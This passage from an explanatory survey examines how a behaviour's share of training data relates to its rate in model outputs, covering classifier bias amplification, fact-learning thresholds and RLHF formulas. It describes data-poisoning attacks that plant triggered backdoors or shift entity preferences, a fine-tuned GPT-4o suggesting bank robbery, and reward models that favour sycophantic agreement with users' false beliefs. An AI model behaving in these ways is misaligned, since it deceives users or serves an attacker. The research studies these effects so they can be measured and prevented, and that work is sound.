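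Leino and colleagues reduced over-prediction by keeping only the most influential features, choosing how many to keep so that accuracy on the training data didn't fall. One of their networks predicted whether a photograph of a celebrity carried the label "attractive". Its over-prediction fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset, over-prediction fell from 47.3 points to 10.0 and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. The amplification in these cases was an error, unlike that of the ideal classifier, which would lose accuracy if its amplification were reduced.

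ℓ1 regularisation, a more common way to suppress weak features, pushes small weights to zero. On a dataset of colon samples, it increased accuracy from 58.5% to 64.5%, but also increased over-prediction of the larger class from 23.1 to 35.5 percentage points. The larger class makes up 64.5% of that dataset, so a classifier that always predicted it would have the same accuracy and over-prediction.

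### Gaps between groups

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term in another sense. They compare how large a model's errors are for two groups, and ask whether training on both groups together widens the gap:

ratio = (gap in error with one shared model) / (gap in error with a separate model for each group)

A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. Their main result is a set of formulas for each group's expected error when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all very large. The formulas cover linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and a random projection of the features stands in for the size of a neural network.

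The formulas predict that a shared model can widen the gap even if the two groups are the same size and neither is linked to a misleading feature. The outcome depends on how many features and parameters there are relative to the number of examples. When there are more features than examples, the ratio peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and it stays above 1 for larger models.

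A strong penalty or a short training time keeps the ratio near 1. In the settings that Subramonian and colleagues simulated, longer training generally pushed the ratio above 1 for models with more parameters than training examples, and below 1 for models with fewer. Hall and colleagues saw the most amplification early in training, but their networks could use an easily learned clue to the label, which Subramonian and colleagues' theory doesn't include. So the two studies don't give a common rule for when to stop training.

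A shared model can also narrow the gap. In one experiment, researchers flipped 5% of the labels on red digits and 25% of those on green ones, then trained networks to classify the digits. Separate networks for the two colours had very different error rates, while a shared network did about equally well on both because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red labels to the green digits. The theory covers only linear models and data that roughly follow bell curves. It predicts errors, so it doesn't show how often a model will produce a particular label.

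In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured rates in a practical task, automated scoring of written test answers. They trained BERT to score short science answers by eighth-grade students in California as 0, 1 or 2, and compared English learners with other students. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data. To imitate a small test, they trained on about 1,400 answers for each of five questions.

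On all five questions, the gap between the two groups' rates of top scores was larger in the model's scores than in the human scores. The model widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the human gap. English learners were fairly easy to recognise here as well. Among answers with the same human score, a simple classifier applied to BERT's internal representations could still distinguish English learners from other students much better than chance.

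Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned to treat the phrasing of other students' good answers as a sign of quality because it saw so few good answers by English learners. They used GPT-4o to write 20 new training answers per question that expressed the content of top-scoring answers the way English learners write. Adding these reduced the excess on four of the five questions and slightly increased it on the other. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners had a similar effect, though on one question the reduction was negligible. These results fit the explanation, but the variation between training runs was often almost as large as the excess.

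### Classifiers that reproduce the rates

Nakkiran and Bansal found many classifiers that neither amplify nor dampen, and their experiment with mislabelled cats was one example. In another experiment, they trained classifiers on ten classes of photographs, ranging from 500 images for the rarest class to 5,000 for the most common. The classifiers got between 9% and 41% of new images wrong, but all of them used the ten labels in roughly the right proportions. They also examined AlexNet, an early image network that chose the correct category out of 1,000 only 56.5% of the time. It labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers, close to the true share of 22.4%.

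These classifiers also had to choose a single label, so it is puzzling that forced choice didn't enlarge the majorities. Nakkiran and Bansal showed the puzzle more clearly by mislabelling a growing share of one class. The most accurate classifier would ignore the wrong label until it covered half of the class and then switch to it completely. Instead, as the share grew, the network continued to give the wrong label at close to the rate in its training data.

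The likely reason is that the network had been trained until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The simplest classifier that does this copies the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the cats in the data carry the wrong label, about 30% of new cats will most resemble a mislabelled one and get the wrong label too. The classifier doesn't use the overall frequency of each label, so forcing it to choose one doesn't make the majority label more common in its predictions than in the data.

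Nakkiran and Bansal proved that, under mild assumptions, this nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces the rates, and they conjectured that other classifiers that fit their training data exactly do the same. The conjecture applies to any division of the images that the same kind of model could learn from the same amount of data. The more accurately the model could learn the division, the closer the match should be.

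Their experiments point to three conditions:

| | The data's rates reappear | The rates change |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the training labels | Every label, even the wrong ones | Incomplete, because of early stopping or strong regularisation |
| The category in which the behaviour occurs | The model can learn to recognise it | The model can't tell it from other categories |
| Number of models | One | A vote among several |

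Voting reintroduces a forced choice. If a classifier takes the majority label of the 11 most similar training images, and each label has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the wrong label wins about 8% of the time. A vote among separately trained networks has a similar effect, because each network behaves roughly like one random draw from the label probabilities.

Stopping training early also tends to suppress the rarer label, because the network hasn't yet fitted the wrong labels even on its training images. Its outputs on new images still resemble its outputs on the training images, but neither set matches the labels in the data. With noisy labels this makes the classifier more accurate, so training choices that improve accuracy can also stop its outputs from matching the labels in the data.

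Hall and colleagues' results don't fit this scheme well. Their networks could learn to recognise inversion almost perfectly, so the conjecture predicts that a single network that fits its training data exactly would reproduce the label rates among inverted images. It allows an error of about 4 points for CIFAR-100, where detection was 96% accurate, and almost none for the clothing pictures. Hall and colleagues found consistent amplification in both. Their networks trained for 500 passes through the data, but weight decay may have prevented an exact fit. The conjecture may also hold only approximately, since Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that some of their own experiments deviated slightly from it.

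## Small shares of a language model's training data

Several studies have trained copies of the same language model on data that differ only in a behaviour's share of the examples. The behaviour's rate in the outputs is rarely proportional to that share, so doubling the share usually does not double the rate.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text that favoured one of two named entities to the pretraining data of a model with 65 million parameters. They then measured how often the model preferred that entity, averaged over three pairs of entities.

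| Added text, as a share of all training tokens | Preference after pretraining | Preference after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% |

The highest share, one token in every thousand, moved the base model's preference by 18.6 percentage points. This share was a hundred times the lowest but had only about six times the effect, so the smallest additions had the largest effect per token. The share of all tokens may also badly understate the conditional rate, because 0.1% of a large body of text could be most of the training text about two particular entities.

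Supervised fine-tuning then removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift caused by the highest share, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. So the effect of a given share of the pretraining data depends on the training that follows.

### Thresholds for learning facts

For some kinds of content, a small share has no visible effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed ordinary web text with short biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens of this mixture, varying the biographies' share. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about one person and checked whether its most probable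 completion was the right fact.

| Biographies' share of the training tokens | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing also scores about 0.4%, so the model had learned nothing measurable from the biographies, even though they made up a fifth of its training data. Gu and colleagues extended the run at 20% to 512 billion tokens, enough to repeat each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. They found similar jumps in the loss, which doesn't depend on always taking the most probable completion, a choice that can make a gradual change look sudden.

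They explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. Let r be the biographies' share of the data, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss on web text that a model of capacity M can reach. Storing a little more about the biographies lowers the total loss in proportion to r × p. Using the same capacity for web text lowers it in proportion to (1 − r) × (−F′(M)), where −F′(M) is the improvement from one more unit of capacity. An ideal learner starts to store the facts only when

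r × p > (1 − r) × (−F′(M))

All the facts are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at about the same point. Larger models reach that point at a lower share of the training data, because they have already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gain less from learning more. If the web loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α, the theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with exponent α + 1. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

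The same reasoning suggests that discarding data could increase what a model learns, and it did. A model with 410 million parameters had an accuracy of 0.4% when 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of its training data. Gu and colleagues then discarded half of the biographies but kept their share at 20%, so each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37.5%. When they discarded three-eighths, it reached only 1.2%. Biographies made up 20% of the data in all three cases, so an auditor who knew only that share could not have distinguished them.

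Gu and colleagues also found thresholds when they replaced the biographies with examples of calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't confined to memorised facts. They expect the jumps to be less obvious in real collections of text, which mix easy and difficult material, because each piece of knowledge may have its own threshold.

### The number of examples

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to training data to teach models a simple behaviour that should appear only after a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of documents was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The models therefore learned the behaviour even when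 the documents' share of the data was about 20 times smaller.

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 3,000 exposures to each biography were not enough when biographies made up too small a share of the training data, probably because the model had much more to store. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, while a rule that links one trigger to one behaviour needs very little capacity. Clean text also doesn't contain the trigger, so however much of it is added, the behaviour still follows the trigger in 100% of the examples that contain it. Neither study compared the two cases directly.

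Most writing habits fall somewhere between these cases. A habit that appears only in answers to one unusual kind of request resembles the trigger, so the absolute number of examples may matter most. Examples of a stock phrase in ordinary prose compete with all the ordinary answers that lack it. Anthropic also limits the finding to simple, low-stakes behaviours.

### Why style comes before facts

Writing style needs little capacity, which may help to explain why it can change after a small amount of fine-tuning. In an earlier study, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They needed to separate the effects of style, topic and facts, so they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts and change only one of the three at a time. For example, one set kept the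 medical content but put it in casual language. The model's leaning towards academic style is then

log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ average loss on the casual versions − average loss on the originals

If this figure rises during fine-tuning, the model has come to favour academic wording for the same content.

Changes in topic and style accounted for most of the models' gains on the abstracts and most of their losses on general web text. New facts accounted for only a small part. The shift in style was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text, where 1,000 to 10,000 documents were enough to produce most of it. Knowledge of facts improved slowly and about equally at every position. A shift in the opening words can matter a good deal because a model that starts in one style tends to continue in it.

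When Zhang and Wu trained less than 0.1% of the models' parameters, topic and style shifted about as much as in full fine-tuning, but the models learned far fewer facts from the larger datasets. A higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) shifted style and topic further but did not help the models learn facts.

They suggest that style and topic are simple features that the model already learned in pretraining. The abstracts also have much the same style, so each training step pushes the model in the same direction, while any particular fact appears in only a few abstracts. If they are right, a stylistic habit should have a much lower threshold than Gu and colleagues' biographies, if it has one at all.

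Adding some Wikipedia text to the abstracts weakened the shift only modestly, so developers can't count on a small amount of general text to cancel a habit in their fine-tuning data. But nearly all the abstracts were in academic style, which means the models were moving towards the rate in their data. These experiments show how fast a model can pick up a style, but give no evidence that it ends up using the style more often than its data does.

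### Behaviour that spreads beyond the examples

Fine-tuning can also produce a behaviour that none of the examples show. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers, all from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. They asked the model 44 other questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this spread from wrong answers in one field to harmful answers elsewhere emergent misalignment.

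Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data it takes to make a model misaligned by keeping the total at 6,000 examples and varying the proportion that were wrong. The model began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice examples were wrong. For computer code, where the bad examples contained security flaws, it took 75%, and the effect was mild. At 5%, the misalignment score was zero in both cases.

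The two thresholds aren't strictly comparable. About ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so some of the misaligned answers after health training may have been to questions on the topic the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues also generated the code examples differently, and the models trained on them tended to answer in code, which the scoring didn't count as misaligned.

Wang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity changed before its answers did. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. It was already much more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it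 in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious character more likely, because this is an easy way to predict the advice and so lower the loss. That character's other behaviours then appear in answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

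The car-advice data contained no bank robberies. The fine-tuning examples had strengthened something the model learned earlier from other text. The effect was also easy to reverse. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

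### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one pattern in a released model's outputs back to its training data. They ran five plain prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose training data is public. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the resulting 20,000 stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Hamilton and Mimno picked out 11 especially common words, including these two, the names Mara and Elara, and jobs such as keeper and clockmaker. At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

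They then searched roughly 4 billion documents in OLMo 3's training data. An automatic classifier identified 78,958 documents from the later training stages as stories, and 3,053 of these, or just under 4%, contained at least one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data.

The 88.3% is not directly comparable with the 4%, because it pools four models and the training data of the three besides OLMo is not public. Hamilton and Mimno also report how often OLMo itself used each word, which allows a closer comparison. The last column below shows OLMo's rate for each word divided by the word's rate in OLMo's training stories.

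| Word | Per million words in OLMo 3's post-training stories | Per million words in OLMo's own stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 10.1 | 1,958.7 | 194 |
| keeper | 10.0 | 713.5 | 71 |
| Elara | 108 | 6,625.5 | 61 |
| Elias | 52.7 | 893.2 | 17 |
| Mara | 21.7 | 84.8 | 4 |
| conductor | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Even for a single model, the increases are very large and very uneven. "Elara" is about ten times as common as "lighthouse" in the training stories but grew by a third as much, and "conductor" became rarer. A word's frequency in these stories can't explain this pattern on its own. These are rates per word, so they don't give the share of OLMo's stories that contain a lighthouse.

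Part of the increase may come from how Hamilton and Mimno made the comparison. They chose the 11 words because the models used them so often, so most were bound to be more common in the models' stories than in the training data. The difference in prompts is a bigger problem. About three-quarters of the training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets derived from it. Many of the training stories are fan fiction or adult material, for which the request often specifies the characters. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how common the 11 words are in the training stories that answer bare requests for a story. If the words are much more common in those stories, some of the apparent amplification would disappear, as it did in Seshadri and colleagues' study of image captions.

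The count of 3,053 stories includes every story with an ordinary word such as "baker" or "mayor", so far fewer of them involve a lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno also did not retrain the model without these stories, which would directly test whether they cause the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the work an end-to-end attribution to source documents, but a word count is not enough to establish that.

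Hamilton and Mimno collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and tested ways of avoiding overused names. When they banned the names known to be overused in the prompt, the models overused other names instead. Deleting the 3,053 stories might likewise only replace the lighthouse with another stock setting. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards the safest stories in their training data, but they did not test this.

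### When fine-tuning restores the right variety

The lighthouse stories might suggest that fine-tuning always narrows a model's outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that SFT can correct a model that repeats itself too much, and also one that varies too much. They measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

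C = Σ p(a)², summed over all possible answers a

R = C for the model / C for people

If people split evenly between two answers, C is 0.5. If the model splits 80 to 20, its C is 0.68, and R is 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36. An R above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's do.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers to one question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth model's was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

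They ran a similar test with programming problems, measuring how alike the solutions were in structure. Two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset sometimes moved a model further from the human level before bringing it closer. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, the model that had started closest to the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically that errors from limited data can raise or lower the ratio. Random differences between training runs always raise the expected amount of repetition, but a systematic error can offset this if it moves probability away from the most common answers.

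They also prove a limit on how far the variety can be off:

|C for the model − C for the data| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible value. If KL is 0.01, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1. This bound supports the expectation that SFT with enough data brings a model's rates close to those in the data.

The guarantee is weaker for rare habits, because a 2% habit can grow to more than 4.5% of answers while adding only 0.01 to the loss. The ratio R can also fail to show a change, because it measures how concentrated the answers are, not which ones are common. If a 2% habit in the data became a 98% habit in the model, the model would have exactly the same C as its data, although its loss would be far higher.

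The survey experiment is also close to the best case for SFT. The model chose from a short list of answers, and the fine-tuning examples had the same form as the test questions. OLMo, by contrast, had to write whole stories from prompts that may have been unusual in its data. After SFT, it also went through DPO and RL, which do not train a model simply to match the rates in its examples.

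## How preference training magnifies a slightly rewarded behaviour

Cross-entropy penalises a model for showing a habit more often than its examples do. A judgement that one answer is better than another doesn't specify how often the model should give either one. In the usual method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to such judgements and train the language model against it. The main limit on a habit in preference training is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a small reward can outweigh that penalty.

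The reward model normally rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))]

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of a request to suggest a drink, where one answer recommends coffee and the other tea. If the two answers have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. If coffee's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 0.04, they choose it 51% of the time. Training the reward model adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to every reward would not change these probabilities.

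If the language model's only goal were a high reward, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL

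Here KL is the average of log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the trained model's answers, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give answer y. KL is zero when the two models are identical, and grows as the trained model more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

### From a reward gap to a new rate

The objective has an exact best solution for each prompt, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can make one answer likelier only by making others less likely. At the best balance, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another no longer helps. The benefit of a little more probability on answer y is

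r(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1]

and at the optimum this must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal solution.

Now suppose that every answer with some habit has reward r₁ and every answer without it has reward r₀. Adding up the formula over each group and dividing one total by the other removes Z:

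new odds = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₀)/β)

A behaviour with a 2% rate has odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, which raises the odds to 3.03 and the rate to about 75%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the rate rises to 99.8%.

The size of the jump reflects a trade-off between reward and penalty. At β = 0.2, moving from 2% to 75% raises the average reward by 0.73 and the penalty by about 0.48. Going on to 99% would add another 0.24 in reward but 0.29 in penalty, so the ideal model's rate is below 99%.

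Raters don't have to favour the habit strongly for it to become common. In each case, the habit starts at a rate of 2%, and the table shows its rate in the ideal solution.

| Reward gap | Comparisons the habit wins | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 13% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.3% | 20% | 75% | 99.8% |
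| 1 | 73% | 5.3% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. But the rate depends on the gap divided by β, so the same β constrains a system less if its rewards are on a larger scale.

Preference training can make a rare habit common. It multiplies the habit's odds by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β, so a rare habit gains if it wins most of its comparisons. A low sampling temperature, by contrast, makes a 2% habit even rarer.

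The number of times a habit appears in preference data is a poor guide to how common it will become. Suppose 2% of the answers in each of two preference datasets contain the habit. In one dataset, those answers win 73% of their comparisons with other answers, and in the other they lose 73%. If the reference model shows the habit in 2% of its answers and β = 0.2, the ideal solution has a rate of 75% in the first case and 0.014% in the second. A few examples may also be enough to create a gap in reward. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that making less than 1% of the preference data favour a particular format significantly shifted the reward model, and that the training methods tested readily exploited the shift.

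### When rewards vary within each group

Real answers with the same habit don't all score the same. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens then. They studied sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but their formulas apply to any behaviour. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then for a given prompt

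change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both taken over the reference model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a large exp(r/β). If p is its original rate, the same result can be written as

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among those without it.

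With a large β, which means weak optimisation, this reduces to something much simpler:

change in rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward) / β

Under light training, a behaviour becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under stronger training this may not hold, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the very highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. As a numerical example, suppose 2% of answers show the behaviour and all of them score 1, while the other answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. The average score is 1 with the behaviour and 0.03 without it. At β = 1, the behaviour's rate rises to 4.5%. Under the stronger training at β = 0.2, it falls to about 0.01%, because the few answers that score 3 take nearly all the probability.

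A behaviour that usually lowers the reward can also spread if it appears in a few exceptionally high-scoring answers. A developer who sees a behaviour become rarer under weak optimisation therefore can't assume that it will keep declining under stronger optimisation.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A reward model can also change a behaviour's rate without any further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect on the rate is exactly

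change in rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer at the median has U = 0.5. At N = 16 its weight U¹⁵ is about 0.00003, while an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.86.

Because only the ranking counts, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10. But selection can't return a behaviour that none of the N answers shows. If 2% of answers show a habit, selection can raise its rate to at most 1 − 0.98ᴺ, which is 28% for N = 16 and 73% for N = 64, even if every answer with the habit outranks every answer without it. The KL-penalised solution has no comparable limit.

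### How raters create the gap

Optimisation only magnifies a gap that is already in the reward, so Shapira and colleagues traced the gap back to the raters' comparisons. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer are log[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability that they prefer it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' judgements exactly, the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

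The reward model can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 95% of the agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 5% win only one in 10,000. Agreement then wins 57% of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.08, so the reward model slightly favours correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, the fitted reward gap can even have the opposite sign from the average log-odds. Shapira and colleagues built an example with four possible answers in which the average log-odds was +0.32 and the fitted gap was −0.07. They also proved that a large enough bias among raters produces a positive gap despite such errors.

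Balanced data don't necessarily help, because raters may favour answers that agree with the user whether the user is left-wing or right-wing, and a reward model can learn from both cases that agreement is good. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might do this because an agreeing answer feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions should produce a more sycophantic model than training on independent raters' ratings. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

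To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, in the form "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". Others challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the responses with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

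On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user's error had a higher average reward than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Part of the measured gap may reflect style, since responses written under an instruction to be supportive could also sound more confident or encouraging, and the comparison didn't control for tone or length.

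Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether the sign of the gap predicts which way behaviour moves. They applied best-of-N selection to a different model that had been through SFT but not preference training. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. Some agreement was to be expected, because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers. But it measured the gap on responses that other models had been instructed to write, and the gap still predicted the direction for ordinary responses.

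They also compared the SFT model with a version trained further by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This result is weaker evidence for the theory. They used an existing PPO model, so the comparison doesn't show that the gaps they had measured caused the increase.

### Subtracting the gap

If a reward gap drives the increase, subtracting the right amount should stop it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief by

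λ = β × log(m₁/m₀)

or by nothing if this number is negative. When rewards are constant within each group, λ is simply the reward gap. They prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, training with this penalty gives the one closest to ordinary RLHF. The penalty only prevents an increase, so any sycophancy already in the reference model remains.

Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use one value for all of them. The average rate then doesn't rise, but the rate on individual prompts still can. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement automatically, and training may produce answers that flatter the user without triggering the detector. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy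 in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal.

### What holds a behaviour back

A negative gap makes a behaviour rarer, and a zero gap leaves its frequency unchanged as long as the rewards don't vary within each group. With a positive gap, even a rare behaviour can become common if optimisation is strong. Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1 − p) nearly removes the effect when the reference model almost always behaves in one way. This is true of weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the exponential can outweigh the factor. The 2% habit reaches 75% even though its factor is only 0.0196. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises a behaviour from 0.01% of answers to 69%.

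Actual training runs probably don't follow the formula at such low probabilities. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run that samples 100,000, and a reward can't directly reinforce an answer that never appears. Direct preference optimization has a related weakness. It implicitly assigns each answer a reward of β × log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns is poorly calibrated where π_ref(y) is small.

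A larger β also holds a behaviour back, but it can hold back behaviour the developer wants too. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of several values of β on a small model, using rewards for correct solutions instead of preferences. On a task called PantryPlan, β = 0.3 kept a measure of diversity at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved the problems about as well as with a rival method. But on a mathematical task, the model trained with the same β found a correct solution within eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for the rival method.

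Finally, the formula describes where training would end up, and developers often stop earlier. Stopping early usually leaves the model closer to the reference, but as Xiao and colleagues observe, it doesn't change the solution that training is heading for. Real reward models and training runs only approximate the ideal ones, so the formula is best read as a guide to the direction and potential size of a change.

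### Preference collapse

The same arithmetic can remove minority opinions from a model's answers. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model trained only to maximise reward will give the first answer every time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of the minority's choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes it as a result of training without a KL penalty, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it can also happen with one.

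Even when the reward is perfectly accurate, the reference model can pull the trained model away from the raters' preferences. At β = 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose raters prefer the first answer 70 to 30. If the reference model gives both equally often, the trained model matches the raters. If the reference model favours the first answer 90 to 10, the trained model favours it about 95 to 5. If the reference model favours the second answer 90 to 10, the trained model gives the first and second answers in a ratio of about 21 to 79, even though most raters prefer the first.

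By this standard, a habit that has a 2% rate in the reference model and wins 73% of its comparisons is underrepresented at β = 1, because it reaches only 5%. That is still more than double its original rate. Xiao and colleagues compare a model with its raters' preferences, while studies of amplification compare it with its training data, so the same training run can make a habit more common than it was in the data but less common than the raters' preferences would imply.

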